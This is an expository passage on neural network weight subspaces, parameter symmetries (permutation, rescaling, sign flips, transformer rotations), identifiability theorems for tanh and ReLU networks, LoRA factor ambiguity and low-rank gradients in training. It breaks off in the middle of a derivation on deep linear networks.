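# Weight Subspaces and the Uniqueness of the Basis in Trained Neural Networks

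## Weights, subspaces and bases: the two questions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which large language models have billions. Training starts with random weights, or those of an earlier network, and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on example data. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different final weights, yet the two networks often perform about equally well. How much of a trained network do the task and the network's design determine, and how much is due to chance?

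Researchers have approached this through two narrower questions. The first is whether the weights of a trained network lie in a small, identifiable part of the space of possible weights, and whether other networks use the same part. The second is about the axes within each layer. A layer represents its input as a list of numbers, one per neuron, so each neuron defines an axis. Researchers ask whether training determines these axes, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons, or whether another run would produce different ones.

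Both questions matter in practice. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that if many networks share a small region, engineers could store each network as a short list of coefficients and adapt it to a new task by changing only those. The axes matter most to people who try to interpret networks neuron by neuron. If the axes recur from run to run, an explanation of one neuron may carry over to the next network. If any other axes would have worked equally well, a single neuron carries no special information and is the wrong thing to study.

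### A network as a point in space

A simple layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W₁, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of W₁x are called pre-activations, and applying the function to them gives the activations of the layer's neurons, or hidden units. A second matrix W₂ turns the activations into the output, so the network computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Real layers usually also add constants called biases, which don't affect the argument.

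Suppose the input is an image of 784 pixels, the hidden layer has 100 neurons and the output has 10 entries. W₁ then holds 78,400 numbers and W₂ another 1,000. Listed in order, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space of 79,400 dimensions, and training moves that point along a path. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that parameter spaces are, with occasional exceptions, ordinary vector spaces, so one can add two sets of weights, average them, or draw a straight line from one to the other. This does not guarantee that the average of two good networks is itself a good network.

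The hidden layer's 100 activations give a point in a second space, the 100-dimensional activation space, which has one axis per neuron. These axes are the network's native basis. The question about location is about weight space, and the question about axes is about activation space. The two are connected because changing the axes of a hidden layer means changing the weight matrices on either side of it.

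### Subspaces, principal components and angles

A linear subspace is the set of points reachable from the origin by combining a few fixed directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. A subspace shifted off the origin is an affine subspace. The difference matters for trained weights because they tend to cluster around a nonzero average. Kaushik and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average and then look for a linear subspace in what remains, so the set they describe is affine in the original coordinates.

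The usual tool for finding such a subspace is principal component analysis. It subtracts the mean from a collection of vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The explained variance of the first few components is the share of the total variation that remains after projecting the vectors onto them.

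Subtracting the mean first ensures that the components reflect how the vectors vary together and not a common offset; *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives the same reason for centring. For example, take two networks with two weights each, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Without centring, the first axis accounts for 99 per cent of their squared length, although the networks do not differ along it. With centring, the second axis accounts for all of the squared length.

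Explained variance can mislead in two other ways. The number of components depends on the threshold the analyst chooses, since the usual rule keeps the fewest components whose explained variance reaches it. A small collection of models also looks low-dimensional whatever it contains. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so 50 models, each treated as one vector, can vary along at most 49 dimensions, even if each has billions of weights.

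Many analyses avoid the second trap by working one matrix at a time and treating its columns as the vectors, so that each model contributes thousands of them. Specifying the matrix then takes a separate set of coordinates for each column, even if the subspace is small. If the columns of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix all lie in one subspace of 16 dimensions, the matrix still has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 free coordinates, which is 1/256 of the original number.

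Two subspaces can be compared by their principal angles, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines for weight matrices in the standard way. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors at right angles to those already picked, until either subspace has no dimensions left. Identical subspaces have all angles at 0 degrees, and orthogonal ones have all angles at 90. In practice, the angles can be computed without a search. If the columns of matrices U and U′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces (unit vectors at right angles to one another), the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the angles.

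Averaging the squared cosines gives an overlap score between 0 and 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the sum instead, and note that when each subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, the sum equals the number of axes the two share. If two subspaces are each spanned by 16 axes and share four, the sum is 4 and the average is 4/16, or 0.25.

Some overlap between subspaces is expected by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it captures a fraction r/d of the squared length of any fixed unit vector. This holds for every basis vector of a second subspace, so the mean squared cosine between the two subspaces is r/d. A lemma in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that this expected value is exact. The formula correctly gives 2/3 for two random planes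 in three-dimensional space, which always share a line, so only the second angle can vary. For 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it gives about 0.004. Random subspaces of a few dimensions are therefore nearly perpendicular when the surrounding space is large. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean angle of about 88.7 degrees in roughly 4,000 dimensions, averaged over 100 random draws.

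The scatter around this baseline is also tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 for 16 directions in 4,096, by the approximation that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive. An overlap can therefore be far above chance and still be small. An overlap of 0.05 is about thirteen times the chance level and more than a hundred standard deviations above it, yet it corresponds to a typical angle of 77 degrees, which most people would call nearly perpendicular. The size of an overlap deserves at least as much attention as its ratio to chance. The random baseline may also be the wrong comparison, since real weight matrices are not random, and Yamagiwa and colleagues urge caution with significance tests that rely on it.

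### Why the choice of axes is a question at all

Without its ReLU, the small network above computes W₂W₁x. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use this case to show how the axes can be meaningless. If we rotate the hidden layer by any rotation matrix O, its activations become OW₁x. If we also replace W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, the output is W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The neurons' values generally change, but the output doesn't. Asking what the third neuron detects in such a network therefore has no useful answer, because another network with the same behaviour has a third neuron that detects something else.

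The trick fails when there is a ReLU between the matrices. Suppose a layer with two neurons has pre-activations (1, −1), which ReLU maps to (1, 0). Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so after rotating back, the next matrix receives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Replacing the reverse rotation with another matrix can't fix this for all inputs. Pre-activations of (−1, 1) should give (0, 1), but the same rotation turns them into (−√2, 0), ReLU maps that to (0, 0), and no matrix can map (0, 0) to (0, 1). The changes that preserve the function are far more limited, mainly reordering the neurons and, for ReLU, scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down to match.

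ReLU restricts how the hidden layer can be rotated because it acts on each coordinate separately, not because it is nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues describe a nonlinear function that scales the whole activation vector by an amount that depends on its length. The hidden layer of a network built with this function can be rotated as freely as that of a linear network.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its directions special. They note that a privileged basis encourages the features a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image, to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. An activation function can also single out directions other than the neuron axes, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats those axes as one common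 instance of a more general idea.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a privileged basis in some places and not in others. Each layer takes its input from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Inside the layers known as MLPs, a coordinate-wise nonlinearity sits between two matrices, so the neurons there have a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, observe that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices alone, so the architecture gives the stream's axes no special role. One could rotate the entire stream, build the opposite rotation into all those matrices, and get the same function, apart from a small dependence on coordinates in the step that normalises the vector.

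Training might still give them a privileged basis. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the step for each weight separately, so rotating the coordinates in which the weights are stored would change its updates. "Privileged" therefore has to cover axes that matter because of either the architecture or the training.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Even a clearly privileged basis may differ between training runs. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, contrast two hypotheses about networks that start from different random weights. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the networks' neurons come to respond similarly to inputs. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks may arrive at similar subspaces of activity, but with axes rotated at random relative to one another. Brown and colleagues frame the test for convergence as whether the two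 networks are the same up to a permutation of the neurons in each layer.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that independent training runs will converge on the same one. Suppose a network with four ReLU neurons must reproduce two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One solution uses two neurons for each input, one for positive values and one for negative values. Another uses the same arrangement for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then recovers the original inputs through the output matrix. Both networks reproduce the inputs exactly, and rotating the pre-activations of either would generally spoil the result, so their axes are privileged. But no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one network into the other, so the task alone does not determine a basis. Only theory or experiment can settle whether training would favour one of the two solutions. Convergence does imply privilege, however, because if neither architecture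 nor training preferred any axes, nothing would make independent runs agree on them.

The claim that weights lie in a small subspace is a separate one. A subspace has no axes of its own. It can lie at any angle to the neurons' axes, and any set of directions that spans it describes it equally well, so finding one does not show that single neurons matter. Conversely, two training runs could produce weight matrices that match neuron for neuron and still use every available dimension.

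The claims do interact when someone compares networks. Reordering the hidden neurons reorders the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂. This leaves the row space of W₁ unchanged, because it lies in the space of inputs, but generally changes the column space of W₁, because it lies in the space of hidden activations, whose axes have been reordered. Two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons can therefore appear to use different subspaces. Anyone who reports that independent networks share a subspace has to say which side of the matrix it lies on and whether the neurons were in matching order.

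### Shared start, LoRA adapters and training from scratch

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network already have their neurons in matching order. Fine-tuning takes a network that has been through a long general training and trains it further on a narrower task. Each resulting network has the base weights plus a change, and keeps the base's neurons in the same order. Networks trained from scratch start at different random points and inherit nothing from one another. Agreement between them is harder to obtain and more informative, since a shared start can produce agreement by itself.

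Much of the available material consists of LoRA adapters, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns only an update BA, where B is tall and thin with r columns and A is short and wide with r rows. The adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted network computes the same outputs as the base. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

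Every column of BA is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so a single adapter lies in a small subspace by design, regardless of the task it was trained on. Whether adapters for different tasks share the same directions is an open question. Answering it requires measuring the principal angles between their subspaces or the explained variance across a whole collection of adapters.

### What each kind of evidence can show

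The strongest evidence about where the weights lie is a mathematical proof that training confines them to a subspace, though it applies only to networks that meet its assumptions. Experimenters can also let the weights move only within a chosen subspace. If the network still learns, that subspace contains a good solution, although ordinary training might have ended elsewhere. Measurements taken during unrestricted training show where the weights go, but only for the runs measured. Surveys apply principal component analysis to the weights of many trained models, and the meaning of their results depends heavily on whether those models started from the same weights.

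Proofs about the axes can establish how far a network's function determines its weights, and hence whether a different basis could have given the same function. Neuron matching finds the best one-to-one pairing between the neurons of two independently trained networks and measures how well the pairs agree. This tests convergence. A poor match shows that the two runs settled on different axes, but not whether each run depends on its own axes. Rotation tests rotate the axes of a layer and record what changes. If the network loses accuracy that further training cannot restore, its axes were privileged. If a rotation lowers the agreement between two separately trained networks, their original axes had more in common than random axes would. This is evidence of some convergence, but the networks may still be far from sharing a basis.

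## What a network's function determines about its weights

Two networks of the same design can give the same output for every input and still have different weights, because some changes to the weights cancel out inside the network. Mathematicians have catalogued these changes, called symmetries, and have asked whether they explain every case in which different weights compute the same function. Where they do, the weights are identifiable up to symmetry. The function then determines the axes of a ReLU or tanh layer, because any other network of that design with the same function has the same neurons, apart from their order and their scale (for ReLU) or sign (for tanh).

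### Permutations, scale factors and signs

A network with one hidden layer and biases computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is ReLU or another activation function applied to each coordinate. Row i of W₁ holds neuron i's incoming weights, entry i of b₁ is its bias, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights.

Reordering the neurons is a symmetry for any activation function that they all share. A permutation matrix P reorders the entries of a vector, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and the output stays the same under the replacements

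W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹.

ReLU networks have a further symmetry, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every positive number c. If D is a diagonal matrix with one positive scale factor per neuron, the output also stays the same under

W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, does not scale in this way. It does satisfy tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so a tanh network allows sign flips. With S a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 or −1, the replacements are

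W₁ → SW₁, b₁ → Sb₁, W₂ → W₂S.

Three ReLU neurons in a layer can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each has a free scale factor. With two inputs and one output, the whole network has 13 weights and biases. For a typical choice of these, the equivalent choices form six separate three-dimensional surfaces in the 13-dimensional weight space, which leaves 13 − 3 = 10 dimensions for varying the function. Three tanh neurons have the same six orderings and 2³ = 8 sign patterns, so the equivalent choices are 6 × 8 = 48 isolated points.

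The number of orderings grows very fast with the number of neurons in a layer. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) count about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ orderings for a layer of 128 neurons, which also has 128 scale factors. They also treat convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. In these networks, one can reorder or rescale channels, each of which is the output of one filter over the whole image. Some networks add a block's input to its output through a shortcut, which forces the channels at both ends of the block to share one order and one set of scale factors. Only the channels inside the block can still be reordered and rescaled independently.

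### The theorems for tanh networks

The first proofs that these symmetries are the only ones were for tanh networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, credit Sussmann (1992) with the result for one hidden layer and Fefferman (1994) with the first result for several. Fefferman's theorem assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and that all biases are nonzero and different within a layer. It also assumes that the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is not one of a long list of simple fractions.

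He extended the network's function to complex inputs. The function tanh(wt + b) becomes infinite at a column of evenly spaced points in the complex plane, t = (−b + iπ(k + ½))/w for every integer k. The column's position gives b/w, and the spacing gives the size of w. Changing the signs of both w and b is the only change to them that leaves the points in place, and this is the known symmetry.

Vlačić and Bölcskei removed Fefferman's conditions. Their theorem allows any feed-forward wiring, including connections that skip layers, and excludes only plainly redundant networks. Every neuron must contribute to the output, and no two neurons with the same inputs may have the same incoming weights and bias, even after flipping all of one neuron's signs. A tanh network's function then determines its wiring and weights up to reordering neurons and flipping signs.

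Vlačić and Bölcskei's general theory also covers other activation functions and explains why ReLU is harder. It uses relations between shifted and scaled copies of the activation function within one layer. For a ReLU clipped at 1, written ρ, one such relation is ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1), so a neuron can be repeatedly replaced with two others without changing the network's function. They proved that such relations account for all the non-uniqueness exactly when they can reduce every network that outputs zero for all inputs to the empty network. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(t)) − ReLU(t) is always zero, but its two neurons are in different layers and no relation within a single layer can remove them.

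### How a ReLU neuron leaves a crease

Proofs for ReLU networks use the kink in ReLU at zero. For example, if a neuron with one input x contributes 2 ReLU(3x − 6) to the output, its contribution is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. The position of the kink gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. The two weights can't be determined separately, because 6 ReLU(x − 2) has the same graph, as the rescaling symmetry requires.

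With several inputs, the kink becomes a crease along the points where w·x + b = 0. These points form a line for two inputs and a flat surface, or hyperplane, for more. The crease determines w and b up to a common factor. If every neuron has its own crease, one can go through the creases in any order and read off each neuron's weights.

A crease does not determine the side on which its neuron is active. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a neuron and its mirror image have the same crease and differ only by the smooth term z. Replacing several neurons with their mirror images subtracts the sum of the terms aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) from the output, where aᵢ is the outgoing weight of neuron i. Adjusting the output bias can cancel the constant part of this sum, but the rest cancels only if the vectors aᵢwᵢ add up to zero. This cannot happen if the wᵢ are linearly independent and the aᵢ are nonzero, so in that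 case the function also determines the side on which each neuron is active.

Neurons in a second hidden layer also leave creases, but these generally bend where they cross a first-layer crease, because the second layer's inputs change slope there. First-layer creases run straight through the whole input space, so one can pick them out, recover the first layer, treat its activations as the inputs of a shallower network, and repeat. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) turns this into a proof for any number of layers. If two networks of the same shape agree on a region of inputs, and both satisfy four conditions, their weights are the same up to permutation and positive rescaling.

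Each condition is needed for a step of the argument. The rows of every hidden layer's weight matrix must be linearly independent, so no hidden layer can have more neurons than the layer before it. Each neuron's crease must pass through the interior of the region under comparison, since a crease outside it is undetectable. Later layers must not cancel the crease. The bent creases of later layers must not line up to form a complete hyperplane, because it could look like a first-layer crease. The limit on width rules out standard transformer MLPs, which have about four times as many neurons as inputs.

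The weights of some networks can be recovered in practice from their outputs. Rolnick and Kording (2020) did this using the creases. Stock and Gribonval (2021) explain in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* that the algorithm chooses inputs and uses the outputs to find the number of layers, their sizes, and the weights up to permutation and rescaling. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, the method requires each neuron's crease to cross those of all neurons in the layers just before and after it. Its guarantee excludes a set of networks that has zero volume in weight space and that Rolnick and Kording did not describe explicitly. The guarantee also rests on further assumptions about the function's linear pieces. Stock and Gribonval also cite an attack by Carlini and co-authors that recovers a remote model's weights to floating-point precision from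 its answers to chosen queries.

### Where uniqueness fails

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any size, Stock and Gribonval show that the function's values on some bounded region determine the network up to permutation and rescaling if and only if two conditions hold. First, the network has no twins, meaning two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are multiples of each other. Second, no group of neurons has vectors aᵢwᵢ that add up to zero, since such a group can be mirrored as a whole without changing the function.

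The second test also excludes dead neurons, since a single neuron forms a group. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Twins create freedom of another kind. When two neurons are exact copies, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. When they are mirror images, their creases can cancel, as in

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t,

which holds for every t. The four-neuron network that reproduces its two inputs from either of two bases also consists of mirror-image pairs, so its ambiguity fits the theorem.

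Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example of an unnoticed group. Three neurons have the pre-activations 2x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of their activations. The pre-activations always add up to zero, so the positive ones have the same total size as the negative ones. Reversing the sign of every incoming weight therefore leaves the output unchanged, although each neuron is now active on the inputs where it used to be inactive. Because the network has no twins, the results of Stock and Gribonval imply that rescaling is the only small change to the weights that preserves the function. The sign-reversed solution lies some distance away in weight space, so testing only small changes would miss it.

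With one hidden layer, all these failures require exact coincidences among the weights, and weights drawn at random avoid them with probability one. But trained weights are not random draws, and a neuron can also be inactive on every input in the data. Deeper networks can fail without any coincidence. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + 1), where u₁ and u₂ are activations of the first layer. Since neither can be negative, the neuron never switches off. Raising its bias from 1 to 2 and lowering the output bias to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. This is a hidden symmetry, one that neither permutation nor rescaling produces. It persists under small changes to all the weights, so such networks occupy a positive volume of weight space.

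The size of these regions depends on the network's shape. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and co-authors in which the chance of having no hidden symmetry rose with the width of the input and the layers and fell with depth. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every design whose input and hidden layers all have width two or more has some region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. "Most" in the title refers to designs, and the theorem does not establish how much of the weight space the region covers. They also found that removing surplus neurons does not always eliminate additional redundancy, which can remain even in a network of the smallest possible size for its function.

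In November 2026, Deng and colleagues published a result about rules that take any setting of a network's weights and return another setting with the same function. They require the rule to be quasianalytic, a strong form of smoothness under which the rule's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. For fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with at least two channels in each hidden layer, they proved that every such rule consists of one fixed permutation and a positive rescaling. The neuron that never switches off is not a counterexample, because shifting its bias preserves the function only in part of the weight space. The theorem implies that no such rule can extend this shift to the whole space.

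### Continuous freedoms in transformers

The symmetries are much larger for pairs of matrices with no coordinate-wise nonlinearity between them. Transformers contain such pairs, for example in attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A head computes a query W_Q x from the vector x at one position, and a key W_K y and a value W_V y from the vector y at another. The inner product of query and key determines how much weight the value receives in an average, and a matrix W_O maps this average back to the residual stream.

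The inner product equals xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, so only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. As Zhao and colleagues show, for any invertible matrices G and H the head computes the same function after

W_Q → GW_Q, W_K → (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K, W_V → HW_V, W_O → W_O H⁻¹.

In a 64-dimensional head, G and H each have 4,096 free entries, whereas a layer of 64 ReLU neurons has 64 scale factors. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) restrict G and H to rotations and use them to bring separately trained models closer together before merging them. They say that permutations fully characterise equivalent MLPs, but they overlook rescaling, at least for ReLU.

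The way many language models encode position restricts G. Rotary position embedding groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. A change of basis must commute with these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that queries and keys can then be rotated only within each pair, which leaves 32 free angles in 64 dimensions instead of 2,016. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down still preserves the function. The freedom in the value and output matrices is unaffected. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete description of these symmetries for standard transformer designs, including those with rotary embedding.

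MLP neurons have no comparable freedom. In the gated MLPs of Llama-style models, each neuron multiplies a linear signal by the output of a nonlinear gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes the resulting symmetry, in which scaling the linear signal's weights by c and the neuron's outgoing weights by 1/c preserves the network's function if the gate is unchanged. According to *GaugeQuant*, the weights cannot fully absorb a general rotation of the neurons, so the network would need an extra operation.

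The residual stream, by contrast, can rotate as a whole, apart from the coordinate dependence of the normalisation step. If that step is RMSNorm, one can remove even this dependence. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The division commutes with any rotation R, since rotating a vector does not change its length. The gains generally do not commute with R, but one can fold them into the next matrix by replacing W with W diag(g), where g lists the gains, and then setting every gain to 1. After that, the network's function stays the same if

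W → WRᵀ for every matrix that reads from the stream, and W → RW for every matrix that writes to it,

with the token vectors at the start rotated by R too. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains as separate parameters and works with a smaller set of changes, in which the stream's coordinates only change order or sign.

All layers must use the same R, because each adds its result to the same stream. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this on a small, randomly initialised transformer with about a million weights. A shared rotation left the predicted next-token probabilities essentially unchanged, while independent random rotations of each matrix changed them significantly. When they replaced RMSNorm with the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, the shared rotation had a very small effect. For a stream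 of 4,096 dimensions, R has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom. The function therefore places almost no constraint on the stream's axes, and only rotation tests can show whether training nevertheless favours some of them.

These changes alter the axes but preserve some subspaces. Multiplying W_Q by G on the left does not change its row space, so the part of the stream from which a head forms its queries does not depend on G. Rotating the stream rotates the row spaces of all heads together and preserves the angles between them. Principal angles between two heads of one network are therefore meaningful without alignment, but principal angles between heads of two separately trained networks are not, because each network could have its own R.

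### Why LoRA factors are not unique

A LoRA adapter has the same freedom as a pair of attention matrices. For any invertible r by r matrix R, its update satisfies

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

This is the same argument as for a hidden layer without a ReLU, which Zhao and colleagues state for any invertible matrix, not only rotations. For r = 16, R has 256 free entries, so the 131,072 numbers in the factors for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix describe an update with only 130,816 degrees of freedom.

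The loss in degrees of freedom is small, but comparing the factors of two adapters entry by entry can be badly misleading. With r = 1 and R = −1, the pairs (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update, yet the cosine between the two B factors is −1. Averaging the factors separately gives zero, while averaging the products gives the correct update. As long as both factors have full rank, the column space of B and the row space of A don't change with R, so one should compare these spaces to determine whether adapters share directions.

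### Symmetries and the geometry of representations

Researchers often avoid the problem of arbitrary axes by comparing representations through inner products. They feed a set of probe inputs to a network and record the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Permuting or rotating the hidden axes leaves these inner products unchanged, but rescaling the axes can change them. For example, if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, the neuron's contribution to every inner product grows a hundredfold.

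Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out how much the hidden activations of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. The symmetries they consider, which include surplus and duplicate neurons, can only add, duplicate or scale features in those activations. Their example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training two-neuron ReLU networks from random weights produced six solutions in two families, and the inner-product tables of opposite families were almost uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took one solution, added a neuron with zero outgoing weight, duplicated that neuron and rescaled both copies. This moved the solution's table towards that of the other family without changing the function.

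This freedom grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of probes, a wide enough network, whatever function it computes, can have a table that correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference table. For ten probe inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. A close match between the geometry of two networks, or of a network and a brain, is therefore weak evidence that they compute the same thing, unless something else restricts the weights.

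One such restriction is a preference for small weights. Theiss and colleagues consider the equivalent settings with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under some further conditions, these settings all have the same geometry whatever the width, surplus features disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks toward such settings, and Deng and colleagues note that it tends to balance each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The theorem covers only networks that reach the minimum exactly, which real training may not do.

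### Equal functions and nearly equal functions

All the uniqueness theorems above assume that two networks compute the same function, usually over a whole region of inputs. Networks from two training runs don't meet this condition, because they make different errors and share only roughly similar behaviour on a finite set of examples. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that requiring networks to agree on just a finite sample can only enlarge the set of solutions. Stock and Gribonval do prove that for a one-hidden-layer network with 784 inputs, 100 neurons and no twins or dead neurons, at most 785 × 101 = 79,285 suitably chosen inputs rule out every nearby alternative except rescaling. However, the right inputs depend on the network, and distant alternatives remain possible.

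Nor does near-equality of functions imply near-equality of weights. Consider

n ReLU(x + 1/n²) − 2n ReLU(x) + n ReLU(x − 1/n²).

This is a tent-shaped bump of height 1/n, so for large n the function is close to zero everywhere. But its sides have slope n, and a network needs large weights to produce a slope that steep. As n grows, the function approaches that of a network whose weights are all zero, while the actual weights move further from zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that sequences of networks like this exist at every depth, for all activation functions in practical use, provided the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

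The theorems therefore cannot predict whether two runs with similar accuracy will have similar neurons. A mismatch would not contradict the theorems, because the two networks compute different functions.

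## Proofs that training can confine weights to a small subspace

Both a network's function and its training algorithm constrain its weights. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradient. If the gradient stays within the span of the same few directions throughout training, the total change in the weights lies in a small subspace. Researchers have proved that this happens in linear networks and, approximately, in a narrow class of nonlinear ones. Whether two runs would end up in the same subspace is a separate question.

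### Why gradients have low rank

Take a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, which computes W₂W₁x and has K outputs. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the desired outputs. The errors are E = W₂W₁X − Y, and the loss is half the sum of their squares. A small change D in W₁ changes the errors by W₂DX. To first order, the loss then changes by the sum of the products of matching entries of E and W₂DX. Collecting the terms that multiply each entry of D gives the gradient with respect to W₁:

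W₂ᵀEXᵀ.

Every column of the gradient is a combination of the K columns of W₂ᵀ, so the gradient's rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most K. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, each gradient step changes the 78,400 first-layer weights by a matrix of rank 10 or less.

*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to linear networks of any depth, where the rank of each layer's gradient is at most the number of neurons in the narrowest layer. In a three-layer network of width 128, narrowing the middle layer to 16 neurons limited the gradient rank to 16 throughout. The number of outputs doesn't limit the rank in a typical language model, which has one output for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, far more than the width of its layers.

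Even if each training step changes W₁ by a low-rank matrix, the total change can have a higher rank. If W₂ stays fixed, every step uses the same K rows of W₂, so the total change in W₁ also has rank at most K. If W₂ learns too, its rows can change direction, and ten steps of rank 10 could add up to the full rank of 100.

A nonlinearity breaks even the bound for a single step. With an activation function φ between the matrices, the gradient becomes

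(W₂ᵀE ⊙ φ′(W₁X))Xᵀ,

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For ReLU, the slopes form a mask of ones and zeros that records which neurons are active on which examples. Suppose a network with one output has two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both targets are 0. Each neuron is active on one example, and the output is 1 on both, so W₂ᵀE is a 2 by 2 matrix of ones, which has rank 1. The mask removes the two off-diagonal entries. What remains is the identity matrix, which has rank 2 although K is 1.

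How far the rank rises depends on the network. Baker and colleagues trained networks with a two-neuron bottleneck and varied the activation function's slope for negative inputs. With pure ReLU, the gradients regained only part of their rank, and as the function approached a straight line, the rank fell back to 2. Reusing weights also raises the bound on the rank. A recurrent network applies the same matrices at every time step and adds up the resulting gradients, so 50 steps can raise the bound from 2 to 100.

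The gradient can be close to a low-rank matrix even when its exact rank is high. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) proves that a rank-two matrix generally approximates the first-layer gradient of a two-layer nonlinear network well. But confinement also requires the gradient's main directions to stay the same during training.

### Fixed subspaces in deep linear networks

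In deep linear networks they do stay put, as Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*. Their network multiplies the input by several d by d matrices and then by a last matrix with K rows, where 2K is less than d. The inputs must be whitened, which means that XXᵀ is the identity matrix and no input direction is larger than another. Each square matrix must start as a rotation or reflection multiplied by a number ε, and the last must start with rows of length ε at right angles to one another. Training must use gradient descent on the squared error over all examples at once, with or without weight decay. Every square matrix then has the form

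W(t) = U₁M(t)V₁ᵀ + ρ(t)U₂V₂ᵀ

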